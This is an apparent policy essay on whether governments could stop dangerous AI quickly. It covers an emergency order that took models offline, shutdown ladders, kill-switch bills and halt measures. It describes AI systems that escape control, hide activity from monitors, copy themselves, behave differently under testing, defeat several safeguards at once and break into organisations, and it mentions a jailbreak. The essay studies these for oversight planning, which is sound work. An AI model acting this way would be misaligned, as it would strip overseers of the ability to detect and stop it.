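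According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it. In October, Conner (2026) could still not establish in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

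## Would an AI crisis call for stopping, building, or both?

The June 2026 order took two AI models offline within hours, but programmers still had to repair the software that officials feared the models could attack. For two weeks, the companies using Mythos 5 to find flaws had to work without it. A crisis can require stopping and building at the same time, and each can hinder the other. Whether an AI crisis would mainly require prohibition, as the argument's third premise states, therefore depends on the kind of crisis.

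| Crisis | What to stop | What to build | Which takes longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model finds flaws in software | Public use of the model | Patches, and the staff to write and install them | Building: weeks for some large companies, many months for volunteer projects |
| A model helps people make biological weapons | Dangerous answers, and the release of similar models | Vaccines, protective equipment, disease surveillance, checks on DNA orders | Building: months to years |
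| An AI system escapes control on computers that officials can identify | The system itself | Automatic cut-offs, and reserves of food and power | Building, which has to be finished before the crisis |
| A model is free to download, or has copied itself widely | Its publication; afterwards, very little | Defenses against whatever the model can do | Building |
| A developer trains or uses a dangerous model in private | The training run or the internal use | Inspectors, reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers | Building: probably years |

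Building takes longer in every row, so a government can't leave it until the crisis starts, though that doesn't make it the more important task.

### Flaws that defenders can patch

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) call the Mythos case easy in some ways. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had early access to the model, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that a few weeks' head start might have been all that defenders needed.

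This seems right for companies that repair their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's shared software have been slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects and knew of patches for 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

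The backlog then grew. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight, and those patches protect only the people who install them. Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked about 6,400 of them.

Outsiders have questioned these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard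 showed 421. The totals may therefore overstate both how many urgent flaws defenders have to fix and how many flaws they have already fixed.

A stop can delay attackers for only a limited time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the hacking skills of frontier models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July, also performed well below the newest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the gap stays at about half a year, even a permanent ban on one American model would delay attackers by only about that long.

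### Biological weapons

Half a year is too short to prepare most defenses against a disease. Even with decades of prior research, Operation Warp Speed needed seven months to reach its first authorized vaccine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect AI models trained for biological research to become useful to people who want to make weapons, much as models trained to write software became good at hacking. They doubt that a country could ever become fully resilient to engineered pathogens. It could still stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but it would have to begin before the dangerous model exists.

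Besides advice, attackers need materials, specialized equipment and practical skills, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments can add checks on all three, and the checks would work whether the attacker learned from an AI model or a textbook.

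Some of these defenses are also prohibitions. A DNA company that has to screen its orders must turn some customers away. But this ban leaves most of the company's sales alone, so it should meet less resistance than an order to withdraw its main product.

Restricting only American models would leave a large gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also get around its safeguards.

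### How much time does a stop buy?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to compare these two crises. A stop gives defenders a useful head start only if they finish their defenses before attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere and before the stop ends. Commey treats both arrival times as random, with a constant chance per unit of time. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ, and the stop lasts for a time τ, the chance that defenders succeed is

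μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers in a race with no time limit. A shorter stop makes the second part smaller. In the first three columns below, attackers need six months on average to obtain a substitute. In the last column, an international ban slows every developer, so attackers need five years. The defenders' times are made up.

| Average time to build the defense | 18-day stop | Six-month stop | Permanent stop for one developer | Permanent stop for all developers |
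|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (for example, patches) | 17% | 63% | 67% | 95% |
| 2 years (for example, a vaccine and stockpiles) | 2% | 14% | 20% | 71% |

A six-month stop helps with patches almost as much as a permanent one, because attackers will probably have found another AI system by then. No stop aimed at a single developer helps much with defenses that are slow to build, so the government has to start building those years earlier or restrain nearly everyone. The model treats a defense as either finished or useless, which understates the value of the 18-day stop, since programmers can fix the worst flaws first.

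Commey also describes how a restriction can delay defenders more than well-resourced attackers. A foreign intelligence agency can steal a model, copy its abilities or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital has to wait. At Commey's baseline rates, well-resourced attackers have a 61 percent chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, and ordinary defenders have a 50 percent chance. This doesn't justify releasing everything, because a public release would most help amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. A stop should instead exempt trusted defenders from the start, whereas the June order exempted them only after two weeks.

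### When people lose control of a system

Loss of control is the crisis that best fits the third premise. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A faster vaccine or a better patch would not end such an incident while the system was still running.

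*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Officials need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but if regaining control would be impossible, only what people did beforehand can help.

Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic mechanism that disconnects the systems until engineers understand the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would have to escalate, perhaps from isolating one data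 center to cutting off whole networks, and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone, because a hidden copy of the system could start again if they lifted the measures too early.

How long a stop holds matters much more here than it did in June. The government could end the June stop after 18 days because the two sides had agreed on a repair. It could not negotiate a repair with a hostile AI system, and a judge could undo the shutdown by suspending it for a week.

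The shutdown could also do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use a measure only when the incident threatens to do roughly as much harm as the measure would. If disconnecting a region's data centers would cost $50 billion, an official who has seen $1 billion of damage will be tempted to wait, even if they suspect that far more is coming. Reserves of food, medicine and power would reduce the cost of the shutdown and make that official more willing to order it, so even a crisis that calls for a stop requires a lot of building beforehand.

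Other preparations might make the impossible cases possible, though costly. For example, robots could need regular permission from human-controlled equipment to keep working, and power plants could have physical switches that hackers can't override. Gruetzemacher thinks such measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, but admits that the examples need much more technical work and that no organization is an obvious candidate to lead the project.

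Somani and colleagues are less confident that a response would begin in time. There is no agreement on what should trigger one. Governments rely mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring to detect problems, and a model may behave differently during tests. If a system has already gained control of significant resources, containment may fail. Stopping a system is feasible while it runs only on known hardware, but someone has to notice the danger before it spreads further.

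### Copies and secrets

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a ban comes largely too late. Officials could still forbid American cloud companies to run the model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that to use a model as large as Mythos, an attacker would need software tools and computing power as well as the weights. A ban on cloud hosting would therefore hinder some attackers, but not a foreign government with its own data centers.

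Preparation also affects how much governments need to ban. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a release partly by how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous for a country with poorly defended hospital systems could be acceptable for one that has already repaired them. Publishing a model's weights can itself help defenders by letting them adapt the model and run it locally, provided that their defenses improve faster than attackers' abilities.

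Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about a government that has prepared none of this. If nobody has developed tests that assume users will strip out a model's safeguards, security agencies can easily persuade political leaders to ban open-weight models altogether, whether or not the danger justifies a ban.

A dangerous model that a company uses only internally raises the opposite problem. It may be easy to stop, since the company knows which computers are running it, but officials may never learn that it exists. Rules about releasing models don't cover it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that the government's erratic response to Mythos gives developers a reason to stay quiet. If a company discovers that its next model could help make biological weapons, its executives may hesitate to tell an administration that might shut them down. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security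 and Technology, 2026) records that the public learned of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, one of which involved an unreleased model, through disclosures by the organizations concerned.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. These measures need staff who understand the information they receive, and *Radical Optionality* argues that building the institutions to govern very advanced AI will take years. A secret training run calls for a stop, but officials can't order one unless they built a monitoring system long before.

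### Resilience instead of restriction?

Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on stops at all. They would rather improve resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They think a government intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens a toolmaker for what criminals might do with the tool, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order, issued about a month after their essay appeared, did all three.

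People who favor building defenses over restricting technology draw their best evidence from computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to the internet. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and distributed updates faster. For years, automated tools have been finding flaws on a scale no human could match, and developers have given many of these tools away. Defenders gained more than attackers because they knew their own systems better. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, using export controls and a criminal investigation of one programmer. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

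Kapoor and Narayanan also think a ban on dangerous AI would keep expanding. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle in AI, where rivals catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If it relied on the ban instead of repairing its defenses, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave the country exposed.

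They acknowledge that resilience can be painful and that restrictions may sometimes help. They accept that government action might have reduced the damage when teenagers knocked major websites offline in the internet's early years, and that limiting access to an advanced model may help for a short time.

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why governments neglect resilience counts against the argument's second premise. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies, hospitals and schools to work together, while the executive branch can restrict an AI company on its own. They therefore expect American officials to find stopping tempting because building is so hard. The response to Covid supports them, since lawmakers dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main domestic spending bill during the pandemic. Warp Speed shows that the government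 can build quickly during an emergency, but the slowest defenses in the table have to be built before one starts.

People who want to stop developing more powerful AI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, reply that society cannot absorb every kind of harm. Companies learned to stop worms because each attack left people able to study it and protect other computers. If an AI system killed everyone or took control permanently, a policy that relies on recovering from mistakes would fail because nobody could recover. In Gruetzemacher's terms, they think the impossible cases are likely and that better locks would not hold against a system much more intelligent than its designers.

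Supporters of a halt can also argue that if competitors would catch up within months, an international halt should include them. The last column of the earlier table shows how much a wider halt could help. The most advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, which might provide the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan say is missing. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly answer that chips matter less if training becomes cheaper, and that nobody has yet negotiated such a halt.

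The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is about misuse, in which a person has to do the harm and usually meets obstacles along the way. They seem to be right that resilience should be the main defense against software flaws and fraud, which are numerous but rarely threaten a whole society. Their argument is much weaker against a system that acts on its own. How much weaker depends on whether such a system could escape human control, which researchers disagree about.

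### Building the wrong thing

A frightened government might also build the technology it fears. The government-led project that Aschenbrenner forecasts would be a fast mobilization, but it would produce more capable AI rather than patches or vaccines.

The United States has twice hurried to build weapons because it overestimated a rival. Scientists urged President Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942, but the Americans carried on and used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany surrendered. In the late 1950s, American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union might soon have several hundred long-range nuclear missiles. In 1961 they could find only four, when the United States had about forty and was building more. Officials had reason to be afraid in both cases, and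 a rival would probably have built these weapons eventually, but the mistakes brought them into the world sooner.

Supporters of a state-led AI project have two good replies. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down when its models become dangerous without falling behind, while companies in a close race cannot. A single project would also give the government one developer to watch instead of several, which would make full compliance much easier.

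But the project's owner would then also be its regulator. Officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to win a race would have to stop their own program, and they might keep evidence of danger secret. Leicht and Phillips-Robins already expect military and intelligence agencies to take over if civilian agencies can't respond, and they warn that those agencies are biased toward secrecy and central control. There was a small example of this conflict in February, when officials considered using the Defense Production Act during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions.

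Speeding up AI development would do the most damage in a crisis over loss of control or a secret training run, where the added capability is itself the danger. The effect is mixed for software flaws. A stronger model helps defenders find more flaws in their own code, but if open-weight developers match it about six months later, defenders face another deadline for fixing them. Producing protective equipment or vaccines faster doesn't create this problem.

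### Which crises make the premise true?

The third premise holds for a system that has escaped control but is running on known computers, a dangerous training run, and a hazardous open-weight model that its developer has not yet published. In these cases, building alone would leave the source of the danger in place. The premise is false once a model is widely available, because little remains to stop. It is also mostly false for biological weapons, unless governments can restrain nearly every developer for years.

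Software flaws call for a short stop that gives defenders time to build protections, and this is probably the most common need. Mythos created this need in 2026, and any company that develops a similar model will create it again. The release of an open-weight model may also need a short delay while officials test it and defenders prepare. Crises that require a long stop seem less frequent but could do far more harm, so a government that planned only for short stops would be unprepared for the worst crises.

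Most of these crises need building as well as stopping, so the famous mobilizations are more relevant to AI than the argument implies. But Operation Warp Speed and the wartime factories expanded after the emergency had begun, when money and public support were plentiful. Much of what an AI crisis would require, such as trained inspectors and protective equipment, takes longer to prepare than a halt to one company's work is likely to last.

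## Could a fast AI stop be carried out, and can it be prepared?

When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic could switch them off because it controlled how they ran. Stopping a dangerous system would be harder if the developer refused or if the system was running on somebody else's computers. American officials have no quick and lawful way to cut the electricity in those cases, though people often suggest it.

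### Six steps, with the power cut last

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out an escalating series of possible responses to an AI system that has escaped control. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
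| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer and the cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data center's operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force other companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-center landlords | There are many companies to reach, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
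| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computers abroad |

The June order needed only step 3. To show how the government might need the later steps, Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data center. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The original developer cannot control the adapted copy, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The danger is deliberately moderate, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilization were at stake.

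In the moderate case, those obstacles matter. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly. Their drafters did not imagine a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act, and they see the grid as a weak backstop.

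A new law would not remove all the obstacles. Cutting grid power might not shut down a data center, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train it.

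The paper's conclusion covers what officials could do quickly and lawfully. An official who believed that hospitals were in danger might order the power cut anyway and defend the decision later. But the emergency exception only lets officials act before holding a hearing; it does not give them powers they otherwise lack. The utility would have to decide whether to obey an order its lawyers considered invalid, which could use up the hours the official was trying to save.

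Encouragingly, once someone has noticed the problem, only one of the ladder's five remaining steps has to work to stop a single copy, which makes this a best-shot problem. If each step had an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. Two things could make the real odds much worse.

- **The steps can fail together.** Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system working against its operators would try to make several safeguards fail at once. If all five steps succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall back to 50 percent.
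- **There may be many copies.** If thirty copies were running and officials had an independent 97 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have only about a 40 percent chance of stopping them all.

Both calculations also depend on somebody noticing in time. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can move to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

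### Matching the switch to the incident

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. But it also quotes President Trump, who has said that people will always have "a little gear" to stop a robot they don't like.

Refineries and chemical plants do have something like Trump's gear. Their emergency systems halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses this comparison to explain what an AI version would involve. Engineers could intervene in the chips, the data center, the network or the software, and the scale could vary at each level. For example, they could block one internet address or many, and disconnect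 one chip or a whole building. An organization other than the AI's developer may control the switch.

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to take broader measures together, which would disrupt their other customers more.

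Before giving an order, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials can't know the source until the incident happens, but they could work out much of the rest in advance, for example by keeping a list of who can disconnect each large data center and testing the phone numbers. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals neglect this kind of preparation and concentrate on who should make the decision.

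Some companies are preparing on their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI overhauled its response system, in which one AI system monitors the written reasoning of others. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic procedures could carry out a stop very quickly, but they would still depend on OpenAI's monitor detecting the problem, and they could not stop a copy on someone else's machines.

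### What a wider halt would need

The ladder is for stopping one system. To stop a whole class of dangerous AI development, a government would need to know where the chips are and what people are doing with them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who all work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list 35 measures that could contribute to such a halt. They rate 15 as facing no technological hurdles, 12 as needing significant effort, and 8 as lacking a working prototype or a full definition. The table gives examples.

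| Aim | No technological hurdle | Needs significant effort | Not yet workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments, inspect data centers | Move chips into a few registered data centers | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Control chip production | Spot new factories, shut down existing ones | Restrict equipment and materials | Check that new chips contain required controls |
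| Control how people use chips | Cap the computing power for training, install controls at data centers | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into the chips |
| Watch AI projects | Mandatory reports, government tests, protection for whistleblowers | Auditors inside each developer | AI systems as auditors |
| Keep models from spreading | Limit the publication of model weights | Protect weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |
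| Slow research | Track key researchers | Define and ban dangerous research | |

These ratings cover only the technology. Shutting down a chip factory requires no new technology, but a government must be willing to close one of the world's most valuable businesses or to persuade another country to do so. Measures that need less political courage, such as chips that enforce limits automatically, tend to be unfinished.

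Barnett and colleagues also describe a "last-minute wake-up" plan for a halt, in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. The leaders first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly late response, but he expects officials to take over AI development instead of stopping it.

Another plan would halt the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are expensive, fragile and few, so rival countries could check that they had closed. Like the data-center moratoria, a halt would affect the next generation of machines far more than the current one, because developers would keep the chips they already own. It would therefore have the most effect if it came early. The paper cites a forecast that the supply of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years.

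According to the paper, AI systems confined to data centers are relatively straightforward to shut down in an emergency, but those that have spread to personal computers may be impossible to shut down. In a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer judged existing technical tools unlikely to work reliably once a hostile system has spread around the world. Vermeer also concluded that sudden action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient, so governments should coordinate before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. Fast orders and better shutdown switches therefore help mainly early in an incident.

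### Who could order a stop?

In June, officials had to stretch export rules to cover Anthropic's models. Several governments have since considered more direct powers, and the European Union already has such a power.

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for California that include emergency shutdown orders, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The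 EU's AI Act had already become law in 2024.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Sanders–Casar bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing, such as a system resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An emergency, which a new law would have to define | No incident needed: a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | The regulator considers action necessary and appropriate |
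| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | Congress, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | The European Commission |
| What stops | Some or all use of a model | A dangerous model; officials could also cap AI that designs its own successors | Development of the banned systems, with a pause on other advanced AI | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU |
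| Court review | After the order, in one appeals court | For a new law to settle | Companies could challenge the law itself | After the order; a lawsuit does not suspend it automatically |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | For a new law to settle | Criminal, going by Reason magazine's account | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
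| Status | In committee | Governor-elect promises quick legislation in January | Not passed | In force, with penalties available since August 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act sets out its procedure in the most detail. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off particular users or shut the system down. An emergency order would work as follows.

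1. The Secretary determines that an incident has occurred and orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries it out as soon as practicable, preserves the model weights and activity records, and tells the people affected.
3. Officials check that the company has complied, for example by inspecting the site.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
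5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

This design would avoid two problems that defeated earlier emergency bans. Congress would have explicitly authorized the shutdown, as it had not done for the eviction ban. A company could challenge an order in only one court, whereas opponents of the workplace vaccine rule could file in all twelve regional appeals courts. The appeals court could still suspend an order, and a poorly justified order would still be vulnerable, as the drilling moratorium was.

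The bill would do less for warning time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long for a system that can copy itself within hours. The Secretary would also have to find that an incident "has occurred", whereas the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An official who discovered that a model could help people make biological weapons might have to wait for an incident before ordering a stop.

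The bill also might not have covered either of the episodes that made shutdown powers a political issue. The Fable jailbreak caused no known harm and involved a user getting around safeguards more than a model pursuing its own goals. The Hugging Face break-in did real harm, but it began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the model attacks another company, but OpenAI could argue the opposite, and it would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

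Smaller operators would escape too. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn less than $500 million a year from its agent. The Secretary could order the original developer to act, but the developer would have no control over the copy. Lieu has said the current bill would not affect models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot fix them after release (Ted Lieu's office).

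Whether the penalties would deter a company depends on its size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million a day is almost 15 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15 percent, and the company might prefer to pay. The larger company would have to defy an order for 75 days before the bill's fines matched the EU's maximum of $1.5 billion. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and few large companies would openly defy a judge.

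California's plan is broader but much less settled. It would require independent safety tests during training as well as after release, so officials might learn about a dangerous model before anyone used it. The plan partly reverses Newsom's position in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, OpenAI, Meta and Google all criticized that bill, and a later expert report on AI policy in the state did not mention a kill switch. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

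The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to a permanent rule than an emergency power. Officials would not have to recognize an emergency, because the ban would already be in force, but they would have to decide which systems have the forbidden traits. In November, Reason argued that the ban would cover AI that people already use. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

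Under EU law, the Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments instead. This process seems suited to disputes over safety standards, where a few weeks of talks do little harm. Withdrawing a model from the European market would still leave it running in America.

Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development, citing the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A judge who agreed could stop all five companies without action by Congress or the president. But in federal court the nonprofits would need to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the worst harm has not happened yet.

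### What could governments prepare?

Governments can prepare in other ways besides creating shutdown powers, and each kind of preparation affects a different part of the delay. Preparation is meant to shorten the time it takes to get a warning and carry out a stop, and to ensure that a justified stop holds for as long as the danger lasts.

| Preparation | Main clock | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
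| Agreed triggers | Warning time | Officials argue in advance about what counts as an emergency |
| Permission-first rules | Execution time; warning time only if inspectors look for problems | Officials can withdraw a permission the same day |
| Shutdown duties for operators | Execution time | Each company knows what to switch off and can do it |
| Drills | Execution time | People find missing contacts and hidden backups before an emergency |
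| Pre-arranged compensation | Warning and holding time | Companies lose less by reporting a danger or accepting a stop |
| A clear law and a written record of the reasons | Holding time | Courts have fewer grounds to suspend the order |

Triggers deserve the most attention, because in most of the historical cases governments took much longer to decide than to act. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the planes keep flying despite its own forecast of more crashes. A rule written beforehand, requiring the FAA to ground any aircraft whose forecast crashes exceeded a set number, would have forced a decision months earlier.

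An automatic trigger will also produce false alarms, especially when real emergencies are rare. If companies reported 1,000 suspicious incidents in a year and 5 were dangerous, a trigger that caught 90 percent of the dangerous incidents and wrongly reacted to only 2 percent of the others would order about 24 shutdowns, 20 of them mistakes. After a few mistaken shutdowns, officials would probably disable the trigger. This is a good reason to tie weak evidence to mild measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability, and to save a full shutdown for strong evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider such a graduated scale.

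Requiring permission first would give an AI regulator some of the FAA's advantages. A licence would have to cover training and internal use to help with a dangerous system that its developer hasn't released, and the informal approval system that has developed since June doesn't do that. Officials would also have to be willing to use the power, which they weren't with Vioxx.

Shutdown duties need drills, because a rule requiring a data center to be able to isolate one customer means little if nobody has tried it. A drill would show how long the operator takes, whether backup power works as expected, and whether customers can move to another service. An operator could practice on a small part of a site without disconnecting everyone. Drills would help least with an AI system that deliberately resists, because no exercise can reproduce everything it might try. Even so, Barnett and colleagues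 are right that it is too late to build the equipment and skills once officials need them.

Compensation is the most neglected item, though it could address one of the main reasons companies fight bans. A law could require the government to pay 80 percent of a company's lost revenue for up to 14 days if a later review finds that there was no serious danger. A mistaken stop that cost the company $30 million a day would then cost taxpayers at most $336 million. The official could act on weaker evidence without ruining anyone, and the company would have less reason to hide a worrying test result or go to court. Limiting payment to mistakes would avoid rewarding developers for building dangerous systems. The reviewers would need to be independent, because the government would save money whenever they decided the danger was real.

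An AI fund could set compensation rates for short stops early, as New Zealand did for guns, and avoid a decade of argument like Germany's over its reactors. Compensation for a permanent ban would be much harder to set.

### Would these powers do more harm than good?

Any official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop one that belongs to a political enemy or gives answers the government dislikes. Fear of such abuse is reasonable, given Judge Lin's ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. A shutdown would also limit the speech of people who use the model to write and publish.

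The AI Kill Switch Act would offer some protection against abuse, because the Secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. Supporters can add that the government already has a similar power under the export rules, with vaguer limits and weaker court review. That argument is only partly convincing, because the bill would leave the export rules in place and an administration that wanted to punish a company could use whichever power had fewer safeguards. A shutdown law would protect better against abuse if it also restricted the use of "is informed" letters against AI models.

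Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names a decision-maker, but its triggers support the rest of their criticism. One trigger is a system concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor. Depending on how strictly officials read that, they could apply it to a model that hid a trivial mistake or ignore one that hid something far more serious.

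It is also hard to know what else a shutdown would break. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases and a power company uses it to schedule repairs, switching it off could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. The bill directs officials to consider critical infrastructure and mentions moving essential users to a backup or an earlier version. That move could work well when the fault is in one new model. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed online, and customers could fall back on them. The move would work badly if the older versions shared the fault or the fallback had never handled that much traffic, which is another reason to run drills.

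Some security specialists see risks in the kill switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would create a new danger, and CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes a similar argument about infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device, promoted by the Clinton administration in 1993, that gave the government a built-in way to read messages. A researcher soon found that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption, few people bought the device, and officials abandoned it.

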